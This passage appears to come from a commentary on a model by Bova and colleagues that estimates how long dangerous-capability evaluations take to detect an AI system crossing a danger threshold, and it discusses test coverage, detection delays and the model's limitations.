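Suppose r = 2 everywhere and capability rises by one unit a year. The estimate is then too low by half a unit on average. When a system has just crossed a danger threshold, the chance of detecting the crossing is zero, because almost no test lies between the threshold and the system's true level. The chance that a round of tests detects the crossing rises to 50% after four months and 90% after 14 months.

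If there are no tests for the first unit above the threshold, the estimate cannot pass the threshold for a year, although the systems keep getting more dangerous, and the chance of detection reaches 50% only after 16 months. These delays come from applying the formula to a made-up case. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier, which track steady progress, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit the delay if capability rises faster than expected. They also warn that competition between AI companies can prevent the build-up of good tests or keep people from acting on the results.

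The advice is reasonable, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that r(y) is hard to estimate. The model also has only one scale of severity, so it can't represent a kind of danger that nobody thought to test for. And in the model, a system always fails tests above its true level, which rules out false alarms. The model can therefore show how additional tests shorten the delay, but not how many false alarms they would add.
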